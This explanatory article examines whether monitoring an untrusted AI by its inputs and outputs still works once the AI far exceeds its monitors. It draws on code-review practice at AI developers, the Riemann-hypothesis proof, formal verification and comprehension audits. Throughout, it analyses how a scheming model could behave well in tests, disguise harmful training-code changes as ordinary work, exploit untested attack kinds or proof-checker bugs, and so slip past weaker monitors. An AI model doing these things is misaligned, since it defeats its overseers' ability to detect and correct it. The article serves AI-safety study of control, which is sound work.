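# Arguments that monitoring an AI by its inputs and outputs breaks down for strongly superhuman models

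## What monitoring by inputs and outputs assumes

Monitoring by inputs and outputs is a way of using an artificial intelligence (AI) that might be working against its developers. The developers record what goes into the system and what comes out, have a person or another program read the record, and block or investigate whatever looks dangerous. They do not need to know how the system works inside. Banks similarly require a second signature on large payments and send in auditors, rather than trying to prove that each clerk is honest. Critics argue that the method breaks down once the AI is far more capable than whoever is watching it, because the watcher can no longer understand the record well enough to recognize what is dangerous.

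An *untrusted model* is an AI capable enough that its developers cannot rule out that it is working against them, though it may in fact be harmless. A *trusted model* is a weaker AI that its developers are confident is not working against them. A *monitor* is a person or model that reads an untrusted model's inputs and outputs and flags or blocks the suspicious ones. A *red team* is a group of testers who play the attacker to find weaknesses in a safeguard. Here they play the untrusted model and try to get something harmful past the monitors. The *capability gap* is how much more capable the untrusted model is than the people and trusted models watching it.

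Monitoring is part of *control*, an approach that aims to keep an AI from causing a catastrophe even if it tries to cause one. *Alignment* is the older aim of making an AI that does not try to cause harm. Redwood, a research group, proposed control as a research agenda. *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a debate among AI safety researchers, distinguishes control from alignment by the reason people are safe. With control, they are safe because the AI cannot subvert the safeguards, even if it wants to. Control prepares for *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. A scheming model deliberately behaves well in tests, so its good behaviour there is poor evidence of what it will do later.

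One participant in the dialogue worries that AI companies will confuse alignment with control. A company that has aligned its model can relax, while a company that relies on control is safe only as long as it stays vigilant. Most of the dispute follows from a further difference, which is that alignment depends only on the AI, while control also depends on the safeguards around it. Control can therefore fail just because the AI becomes more capable, even if its goals stay the same.

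### An AI that writes its successor's training code

Suppose a company has an untrusted model write the code used to train its successor. The model prepares the training data, writes the programs that score the successor's answers, and fixes whatever breaks. It submits each piece of work as a proposed change to the company's code. A trusted model reads every change and rates how suspicious it looks. People then read the most suspicious changes closely, and the company accepts the rest. The company fears a change that looks like ordinary engineering but leaves the successor pursuing goals that nobody at the company chose.

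This is close to present practice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an 11-week investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that people still run the process. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also concluded that AI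 cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The imagined company differs from Anthropic in two ways. Anthropic's reviewer is Claude itself, whereas the imagined company uses a weaker model, because a model that might be scheming may not judge its own work honestly. Anthropic also built its review mainly to catch mistakes, which don't adapt to the reviewer as a scheming model can.

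### Three assumptions

The company's confidence in its review rests on three assumptions:

- People can tell a harmful output from a harmless one when they look closely.
- The weaker model knows which outputs to pass to them.
- The testers' best attack is at least as good as the AI's own best.

The assumption about people concerns what they can judge when they look closely, and much real review is not close. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), which announced a review tool in March, relayed complaints from customers that their developers were stretched thin and skimmed many changes. A company can fix skimming with more reviewers or more time. The assumption is that a competent engineer with a free week and every tool she asks for can tell whether the change in front of her does harm.

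For most code, the answer currently seems to be yes, with some signs of strain. Many of Anthropic's staff judge Claude's code to be roughly as good as human code, and the company counts code as good only if another engineer can understand it and build on it. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. Engineers on large projects have long worked without knowing all of the code, and they can look up the parts they need. However, whether a change is harmful often depends on what distant parts of the code do with it, and a reviewer who doesn't know those parts exist won't look them up.

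Reviewers also miss things they can understand. When Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over past changes to its code, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, which were all accidental. An author who wanted a fault to survive could choose a kind that reviewers tend to overlook.

The assumption about the weaker model matters because of the volume of changes. The changes entering Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese trade-press summary of the Claude Code team's account. Suppose the imagined company receives 30,000 changes a day and has enough people to read 300 of them closely. The weaker model must then rank a harmful change among the most suspicious 1%. If it ranks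 the change lower, the human reviewers never see it, however skilled they are.

The Claude Code team already lets software decide which changes people review. According to @IT, an automated classifier sorts each change into low, medium or high risk. Low-risk changes, which include edits to documentation and wording, need no human approval, medium-risk changes need one and high-risk changes need two. Another classifier can flag a change for human review even when its tier doesn't require it. In November 2026 Anthropic began offering customers a similar arrangement, Claude Ship, in which Claude can write, review and approve changes under rules the customer sets, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude can now write, review and approve its own code*.

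Between June and September, the number of changes merged by the Claude Code team more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to reverse fell by over 40%. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) gives the goal as the least human review time that does not raise the number of reversals or incidents. This is a sensible measure for catching bugs, since people usually notice the effects of a bug that matters. It is a poor measure for catching scheming, because a change is reversed only after somebody notices a fault, and a harmful change that nobody notices does not worsen the figures.

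That leaves the testers. The company cannot learn how well its review works by waiting for the untrusted model to attack, so it has a red team attack in the model's place and counts how many attempts the review catches. Let *f* be the chance that the weaker model flags a harmful change, and *h* the chance that people, having received it, recognise the harm. The chance *c* of catching the change is then

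*c* = *f* × *h*.

If both chances are 90%, the review catches 81% of harmful changes and misses 19%. That miss rate matters less when an AI needs several harmful changes to achieve anything, because it must get all of them through. If it needs five, and each catch is independent of the others, the chance that all five get through is 0.19^5, or about one in 4,000.

The small number depends on why the monitors miss 19% of attacks. They may miss any attack by chance about one time in five. Or they may always catch four out of five kinds of attack and never catch the fifth, in which case an AI that finds the fifth kind can use it five times and succeed every time. A red team's measurements apply to the real AI only if the testers have tried the attack that the AI would choose, or one at least as hard to catch. Otherwise *c* measures only how well the review catches the red team's attacks.

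Whether each assumption holds depends on how capable the watchers are relative to the AI. Whether people can recognise harm depends on how well the AI can conceal it from them. Whether the weaker model flags the right changes depends on how well the AI can make a harmful change resemble the thousands of harmless ones around it. The red team has to be as good as the AI at inventing attacks. A review process that was adequate for last year's model can therefore be inadequate for this year's, even if the process hasn't changed.

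The monitors do not need to be as capable as the AI. They can rerun its code, compare thousands of its outputs, and stop work for a month if something troubles them, while the AI may get no chance to practise against the real review and may lose everything if it fails once. These advantages can offset a modest gap in capability. Monitoring can also improve if the developers come to trust stronger models and use them as monitors, so the gap that matters is between the untrusted model and its most capable monitor. But if that gap keeps widening, the same advantages have to make up for a larger and larger difference.

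The assumptions also fail together. If the AI produces a harmful change that works by a principle no person has thought of, people may not recognise it on close reading, the weaker model has probably seen nothing like it, and the red team did not test for it. Against such an attack, the company has closer to one layer of protection than the several it may think it has.

### Kinds of superhuman ability

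How wide the gap must become before monitoring fails depends on what "more capable" means, and writers use "superhuman" in several senses. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever (quoted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This definition is too blunt for judging whether review works. It compares the machine with a single person, but the reviewers are a team with tools. It requires the machine to be better at everything, though an advantage in a few areas might be enough to defeat the reviewers. It also does not separate the ways a machine can surpass someone.

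An AI that works faster than people, or runs in many copies, can produce more work than reviewers have time to read. Reviewers then rely more on the weaker model that decides what they read, but speed and numbers do not make the work impossible to understand. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, though an engineer could presumably have followed any one of the fixes.

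A machine may also be better than the best expert at something experts do. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average; in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic calls the newer result superhuman, and it plainly is when compared with a person's work in a day. The comparison does not show what a team of specialists could achieve in three months. The task is also easy to check, because even someone who couldn't have written the program can time it and run the checks.

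No team of experts could have produced certain other outputs, even with months of work and the best tools, but a team might still follow them once shown. Mathematics has many proofs like this, which were very hard to find but which a good student can now read. This ability threatens monitoring mainly by weakening red-teaming. If the AI can devise an attack that no tester could have devised, the tests did not include it, even if a reviewer who happened to read it closely would recognize it.

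The last category is outputs that experts cannot understand even when they have the finished output and time to study it. They cannot work out what it does or why it is there. Close reading fails for these outputs, and hiring more readers does not help.

From here on, *strongly superhuman* means able to do things that a team of the best human experts could not do, or could not understand, even with months and good tools. A model does not qualify just because it is fast, runs as many copies, or beats an expert who has only an afternoon. The definition includes a team, months and tools because real developers would have all of these if they thought the stakes were high enough. If monitoring failed only because one tired engineer was doing it, they could hire more engineers.

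### Uneven ability

The definition applies field by field, because no AI is equally good at everything. Researchers call such uneven ability "jagged". *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report carried by AAP, described systems that had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025 but still failed at some seemingly simple tasks.

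Claude's record at Anthropic in the first months of 2026 shows the same pattern. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and had models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The model that sped up code more than an expert could in a day was still worse at deciding what to try next than a researcher who was choosing well.

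For monitoring, which of an AI's abilities are strongly superhuman matters more than how superhuman they are on average. Go programs have been far better than the best human players for years without endangering anyone, because skill at Go doesn't help a program get past a code reviewer. But an AI that is far better than people at finding flaws in software may find them in the software that records and checks its own outputs. Anthropic reports that in its first weeks on a project to secure important software, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, enough that the bottleneck became patching them rather than finding them. Superhuman persuasion is also dangerous, because the monitors include people who read the AI's outputs.

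For an AI that writes its successor's training code, the relevant abilities are programming, knowledge of how training shapes a model, computer security, and a sense of what reviewers notice. A serious weakness in any of them may be enough to protect the company. For example, a model that writes brilliant code could well get caught if it has little idea which changes will arouse suspicion. But a model of roughly human ability overall could defeat its monitors if it were strongly superhuman at one or two of these things, so a single score for general capability is a poor guide to whether review still works.

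Developers may not know how capable a model is at each task. One participant in *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* points out that language models are vastly superhuman at predicting the next word of a text, which is what developers first train them to do, and that nobody can elicit comparable ability at any other task. The participant fears that an AI might pursue its own objectives more competently than it performs in any test its developers run. Another participant replies that control only needs to account for the abilities the AI can elicit from itself, which may make things easier, but grants that the problem could be bad for wildly superhuman abilities.

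### Early transformative AI

*Early transformative AI* means the first AI systems that can substantially reduce the risk from later ones, mainly by speeding up safety research. The definition doesn't specify how far these systems surpass people. A system could qualify by doing competent research very quickly and in large quantities, even if experts could follow everything it produced.

The participants in the dialogue discuss using such systems to work out how to align their successors, to build safeguards that hold against somewhat stronger models, and to demonstrate the dangers clearly enough that governments and companies agree to go slowly. They also discuss using them to improve computer security, which would leave fewer openings for an AI that turned hostile.

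Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they could close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, so it is better evidence that AI can run safety experiments than that it can make later systems safe. Research of this kind can also look sound but be wrong, even if the AI doing it isn't scheming.

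Critics of monitoring argue that its three assumptions fail for strongly superhuman models, so developers who rely on it will eventually find that it no longer works. Proponents of AI control concede that monitoring fails for sufficiently capable models, but reply that it only needs to work for early transformative AI, which can then help make later systems safe by other means.

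## Outputs that people cannot understand

Suppose the company's untrusted model submits a change that makes its successor learn much faster, and none of the engineers can work out why. The weaker model has flagged the change, and a team has spent a month on it. They still have to accept it or turn it down. Critics of monitoring expect a strongly superhuman model to put its reviewers in this position regularly. Their argument runs as follows:

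1. The useful work of a strongly superhuman model will include outputs that no expert understands.
2. Nobody can judge an output safe without understanding it.
3. So reviewers must either reject much of the useful work or accept it blindly.

An *illegible output* is one whose workings or purpose experts cannot understand in the time they have. Students may learn it from a textbook ten years later, but the company that built the model has to decide now whether to accept it. Rejecting illegible work would give up much of what the model was built to do, but if the company accepts the work without understanding it, its human review of those outputs is a formality.

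A strongly superhuman model's useful work will plausibly include outputs that people cannot understand, but the definition does not require this. A model also qualifies if no team could have done its work but people can follow it afterwards. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a result that the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had not expected to see in his lifetime. Researchers who analysed the proof found many familiar ideas in it. Keating said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that people had toyed with these ideas but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine them. Developers can also ask a model for work that people can follow and accept somewhat worse results. How much worse depends on the field and on the capability gap. But as the gap widens, it becomes harder to believe that the best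 way of doing something will usually be one that people can follow.

### Length, purpose and unknown causes

Some outputs are illegible only because they are long. Claude recently rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The result is 13 million lines long, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Nobody will read all of that, but mathematicians already understood the 129-page proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. A reviewer can read any passage of such an output and can ask for a shorter version. A model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers, can also be too long for people to read.

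In other outputs every step is clear but the purpose is not. *mathematical understanding*, a philosophical paper about proofs, has a small example. The ancient mathematician Diophantus noticed that if two numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product, 65, is 7² + 4². The proof multiplies out (*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²), subtracts 2*abcd*, adds it back again, and regroups the terms:

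(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)².

Any student can confirm each line, but few could say why anyone would think of subtracting 2*abcd* and adding it back. One explanation is that the formula describes how the sizes of two complex numbers combine when multiplied, but complex numbers appeared more than a thousand years after Diophantus. An unexplained step in mathematics is harmless if it is valid. A reviewer of training code has more reason to worry, because an unexplained step might serve a purpose that the author is hiding.

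Finally, an output may work for reasons that nobody knows, as neural networks already do. Engineers can read all the code that trains a model, but they cannot tell from the resulting billions of numbers why the model behaves as it does. Similarly, a superhuman AI researcher might produce a training method that improves scores without anyone being able to explain why.

People accept some things without knowing why they work. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still cannot fully explain how they work. They rely instead on trials and long experience, which are good evidence because an anaesthetic does not behave better in a trial than in an ordinary operation. A successor that a scheming model had helped to train might behave better in tests than in actual use, so a good test record would reassure the company much less.

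### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians accepted, with good reason, an output that none of them understood. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It states that the zeta function, whose behaviour determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½.

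On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had chosen the approach, but near the end Claude "far outpaced me", he wrote in the announcement, which Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. The code filled 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

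Specialists certified the proof the next day. They came from the Lean Focused Research Organisation, a non-profit that develops the Lean language, and from the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. They confirmed that all the files compiled, that the proof relied on no extra assumptions, and that several separately written checkers accepted it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they also used two independent tools to confirm that the statement Alpöge proved matches Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

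James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, said no human yet fully understood the proof. He was still 98 or 99% sure it was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Alpöge admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Brian Conrad of Stanford University thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand, though he was criticizing Alpöge's conduct, not the mathematics. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, but wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

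Much of the proof's illegibility came from its length. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter versions. One, written to be readable, has about 300,000 lines, and the other has about 76,000, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Removing unused code would not have been enough, since volunteers found that they could cut only about 8% of the original that way, ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports. Sernau's team restructured the whole proof and replaced some parts with new arguments. The compact version is not much longer than the computer-checked proof that four colours are enough for any map, which Georges Gonthier completed in 2005 in roughly 60,000 lines, according to zoep's *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

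Shortening the proof did not make anyone understand it. Sernau's team noted that no mathematician had yet read all of the shorter version. Rubinstein, with help from several AI models, has been writing up the ideas in ordinary mathematical prose. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still had gaps.

People may well come to understand the Riemann proof. In August Anthropic published an earlier attempt on the hypothesis, in which Claude failed but made progress on a related problem. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then confirmed that progress by a more intuitive route and went further. So people may be able to understand the Riemann proof after some months of work, even if they could not have found it in the time. Mathematicians had good reason to believe the proof well before then.

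### Why a small program can certify the proof

A formal proof is, roughly, a very long list of statements. Each must be an axiom, a definition, or a statement that follows from earlier ones by one of a small number of rules. The checker goes through the list one statement at a time and confirms that each inference follows by the rule given. It does not need to represent the overall strategy or why a step is useful. Checking a longer proof therefore takes more computing but no more insight. Compiling Alpöge's files took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to ITHome.

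Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. People can read it, and they have written versions in several programming languages, so a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that the kernel, unlike an AI model, follows fixed logical rules and uses no statistical guesswork. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does not matter if a model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker rejects the result and the model has to try again.

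This makes proof checking much less sensitive to the capability gap than human review is. A clever author can mislead a human reviewer, but a correct kernel rejects an invalid step no matter how capable the author is. Mathematicians would have had nearly the same reason to believe the Riemann proof if they had thought Claude was trying to deceive them. But kernels can have faults. The release notes of Lean (2026) record that a July update fixed one that could have let a false proof through. Understanding AI concludes that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the programs that checked it have unnoticed bugs, which is unlikely but a bigger concern when the author might be looking for such bugs.

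People also had to understand what the proof proved. Lean can confirm that the 17 million lines establish the statement at the top of the file, but only a person can judge whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had already settled this by adding a definition of the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes. The statement is a few lines long, and anyone who knows the subject and Lean can read it.

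The premise that nobody can judge an output safe without understanding it is therefore too strong. Critics can repair it by saying that people must either understand the output or have an exact statement of its requirements and a reliable way to check that it meets them. The proof met the second condition. How much this helps monitoring depends on how many of a model's outputs could meet that condition.

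### What a specification leaves out

A *specification* states exactly what an output must satisfy, so that someone can check the output against it. The specification of a proof is the theorem. People want little more from a proof than that it meets this specification, because the main harm a proof can do is to make people believe something false.

The company wants to know that a change to its training code will do no harm, but nobody knows how to write that as a specification. The code adjusts billions of numbers inside the successor, and whether the change is harmful depends on what the successor later does, who uses it, and what follows. Someone would have to define harm exactly, connect that definition to the numbers, and then prove that training with this code on this data never produces numbers that fit the definition. Each of these is an unsolved research problem.

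Some narrower claims are easy to state exactly. If the untrusted model submits a faster version of an existing program, the specification can be that the new version always gives the same results as the old one. If the old version was safe and a proof of this equivalence has been checked, the company could accept the new version without anyone understanding how it works. The company could also ask the model to rewrite an illegible program in a readable form and prove that the two are equivalent, so that people need to review only the readable one. This helps when a program is illegible because it is long or convoluted, but not when the readable version works for reasons nobody knows.

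Security properties are one example of a practical specification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a large project with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, which means proving that software meets a specification. Such proofs used to take experts years. In this project, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software.

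OSS-Fuzz runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries, would not fail under stated conditions. RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* reports that a typical proof had about 600,000 lines and that Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, confirmed the proofs. The work also exposed bugs that testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of almost 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. A tester would have had to think of trying that combination, whereas a proof has to cover every input in the specification.

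The guarantees hold only for the properties, inputs and assumptions named in each proof. They cover programs that do one thing at a time, compiled for one family of processors and running in a simplified model of Linux. They also do not establish that a library does its job properly. An image decoder that turned every picture upside down would satisfy a specification that rules out only crashes.

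Crashes are a convenient target because almost the same rule applies to every program, which is that it should not write to memory that does not belong to it. Other rules depend on what a program is for, and programmers often leave them unwritten. Anthropic tested how much these unwritten rules matter, using 21 known bugs that each broke such a rule. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs when it reviewed the code alone, and 20 when the researchers also supplied the rule. When the model instead tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found 8 without the rule and all 21 with it.

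Part of that gain surely came from the hint, because the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke. A reviewer looking for deliberate harm does not know which rule the code's author has chosen to break. More capable models can infer more of the rules for themselves. Given only the code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory probably explains some of that difference, since the recent models could recall most of the older bugs when asked about them without the code. Among the nine bugs that no model recalled, Mythos 5.2 found five and Sonnet 4.5 found none. This is a problem for monitoring because the models best able to work out what code should do are also the ones that developers have most trouble ruling out as schemers.

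### When checking is easier than finding

Reviewers can sometimes check the work of a more capable author because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, someone who wants to factor 8,051 can divide it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, and will succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Someone who is given the answer 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. For much longer numbers, the multiplication stays quick while the search becomes far slower.

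The difference is even greater for formal proofs. A program can always check whether a given proof is valid, but no program can determine, for every statement in a rich enough area of mathematics, whether a proof exists, as changkun explains in *The Mathematician at the Wall*.

Checking an answer can take as much work as finding it when the answer is that something does not exist. Suppose someone reports that 7,919 has no smaller factors except 1. There are no factors to multiply together as a check, so a person who knows only trial division has to repeat all 23 divisions that the first person made. Mathematicians can write a short certificate showing that a number is prime, which a checker can confirm without repeating the search, but they needed a good deal of theory about primes to develop this method.

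One example of harm refutes the claim that a change is harmless, but establishing the claim means ruling out every way the change could do harm. The Riemann hypothesis also claims that something does not exist, namely zeros of the zeta function in the wrong places. In 2021 Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported that they had confirmed it by computer for trillions of zeros, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. That did not settle the question, because there are infinitely many zeros and a proof must cover them all. The company can likewise test a change on millions of inputs without learning what it does on the rest, and unlike the mathematicians, it has no exact statement of harmlessness to prove.

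Checking also becomes unreliable when it depends on judgment. The product of 83 and 97 is the same whatever the person who supplied the numbers wanted. But when an engineer judges whether a design looks sound, a capable designer can choose one that looks sound even if it isn't. Alignment research is even harder to check, because experts disagree about what a correct answer would look like.

### Comprehension audits

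A company that cannot specify harmlessness can require its staff to understand what they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposed a way to check whether they do. The proposal mainly addresses the volume of AI output, which Bodkin and colleagues expect to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand the outputs.

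They support this with an analysis of code changes in open-source AI projects. The amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor almost tripled between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. Fewer comments need not mean less understanding, and AI companies may review their own code differently. But the companies' figures do not show that people understand the work either. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development by August 2026. It defines this as Claude completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result, which the person could do without understanding the work.

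Relying on AI may also weaken people's ability to understand its outputs. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Developers who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code than those who did not.

The audit would measure how well the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. Auditors would choose an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method, study it, and then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting like an oral examination, which might last ninety minutes. Staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers. Together, they would have to show that they thoroughly understand the design, the software's behaviour and the reasons for their main decisions, and that they are familiar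 with the results. The auditors would look for evidence that staff understood all this when they approved the work, so that people could not pass by studying afterwards.

A team could pass, pass on condition that it fixed some gaps, or fail. If it failed, the company would have to hold back every release that depended on the work, including internal releases, until the team had fixed the gaps in its understanding. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases.

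Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share *p* of all contributions would fail, and the auditors choose *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a quarter of contributions are below standard, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one. If a twentieth are below standard, it takes 90 audits. The audits could therefore reveal that a company's staff had widely stopped understanding their work, but they would almost certainly miss a single harmful change among tens of thousands.

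The proposal also exempts staff from explaining why a trained model behaves as it does, beyond what the industry generally knows. Every team would fail without this exemption, because nobody can give such an explanation. But the exemption excludes much of what the imagined company most needs to know. An engineer could pass by describing exactly what a change does to the training code, while having no idea how it affects the successor's goals.

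No frontier developer has yet tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues describe them as an early warning and a brake, and do not expect them to make automated research safe. If the model became strongly superhuman, honest auditors would presumably fail more and more of its work. This would keep the company from blindly accepting work that people cannot understand, but the company would have to do without that work or wait until people understood it. A company would find this hard to keep up if its competitors did not do the same, and Bodkin and colleagues regard outside mandates that bind all of them as the strongest remedy.

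## Harmful outputs that weaker monitors cannot recognise

Engineers can tell when they don't understand a change, but they have no such warning when a harmful change looks ordinary. Suppose the untrusted model submits a short, tidy change that makes training data load faster but also shifts the successor model towards goals that nobody at the company chose. The trusted model ranks the change as less suspicious than thousands of others, so nobody reviews it.

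Critics of monitoring expect weaker monitors to miss harmful outputs more often as the capability gap widens. A more capable model can better predict what will look ordinary to the monitor. It also has more ways to do harm, so it is more likely to have one that resembles ordinary work. Monitoring then depends on how well a weaker monitor can still distinguish harmful from harmless work, which takes two numbers to measure.

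### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

A monitor's *catch rate*, *f*, is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, *a*, is the share of harmless outputs it flags. A monitor that flags everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless, so both rates are needed to judge a monitor.

The imagined company can read only 300 of its 30,000 daily changes closely, so its monitor's false-alarm rate cannot be much above 1%. Suppose three of the 30,000 changes are harmful. A monitor that catches half of them, with a 1% false-alarm rate, flags about 300 harmless changes and one or two harmful ones on an average day. About one in 200 flagged changes is harmful, compared with one in 10,000 overall, so reviewers find far more harmful changes than if they picked changes at random.

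If the catch rate drops to 1% as well, the monitor still flags about 300 changes a day, but now only one flagged change in 10,000 is harmful, the same as in the whole pile. The reviewers might as well draw lots. In general, a flag multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by the ratio of the two rates:

odds after a flag = (*f* / *a*) × odds before.

When the two rates are equal, neither a flag nor its absence changes the odds, whether both rates are 1% or both are 90%. The company might not notice that the rates had become equal, because the monitor would still flag 300 changes a day and reviewers would still find ordinary bugs in some of them.

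A monitor can usually catch more harmful outputs by flagging more outputs overall, but it then raises more false alarms. The largest possible gap between the fraction of harmful outputs it flags (*f*) and the fraction of harmless outputs it flags (*a*) depends on how much the two kinds of output differ. Each kind has a probability distribution, which gives the chance of every possible output. The largest *f* − *a* that any monitor could achieve is called the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

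For code changes, this distance should be 1. If a change's harm depends only on the change and the systems it enters, no change is both harmful and harmless, and an observer who could trace every effect would never be wrong. The critics therefore have to argue that a weaker monitor can fail to tell harmful work from harmless work even when the two differ completely, which is a stronger claim than that they can be similar.

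### Differences that a limited observer cannot detect

Cryptographers have worked with differences of this kind since the early 1980s. They call two distributions *computationally indistinguishable* if no observer with a realistic amount of computing power can tell samples of one from samples of the other noticeably better than by guessing. If *f* is the chance that an observer flags a sample from the first distribution and *a* the chance that it flags a sample from the second, the definition requires that

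|*f* − *a*| ≤ *ε*

for every efficient observer, where *ε* is negligibly small. (In the full definition the samples have an adjustable size *n*. An efficient observer's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, and *ε* shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of *n*.) In other words, every efficient monitor has a catch rate almost exactly equal to its false-alarm rate.

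The standard example is a program that stretches a short random number into a long one. It might take 256 random bits, called the seed, and produce a million bits that look random. There are only 2^256 possible seeds, so the program can produce at most a tiny fraction of the 2^1,000,000 strings of that length, and the total variation distance between its results and truly random strings is almost exactly 1. An observer with unlimited time could tell the two apart almost without error by checking whether any seed produces the string. But there are about 10^77 seeds, far too many for any computer to try, and if the program is well designed, nobody who lacks the seed can do better than guess. Much everyday encryption relies on programs like this.

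The example shows that an observer may be unable to find a large difference between two things, even with many samples. If an observer gains at most *ε* from one sample, it gains at most *kε* from *k* samples, which is still too little to be useful when *ε* is small enough.

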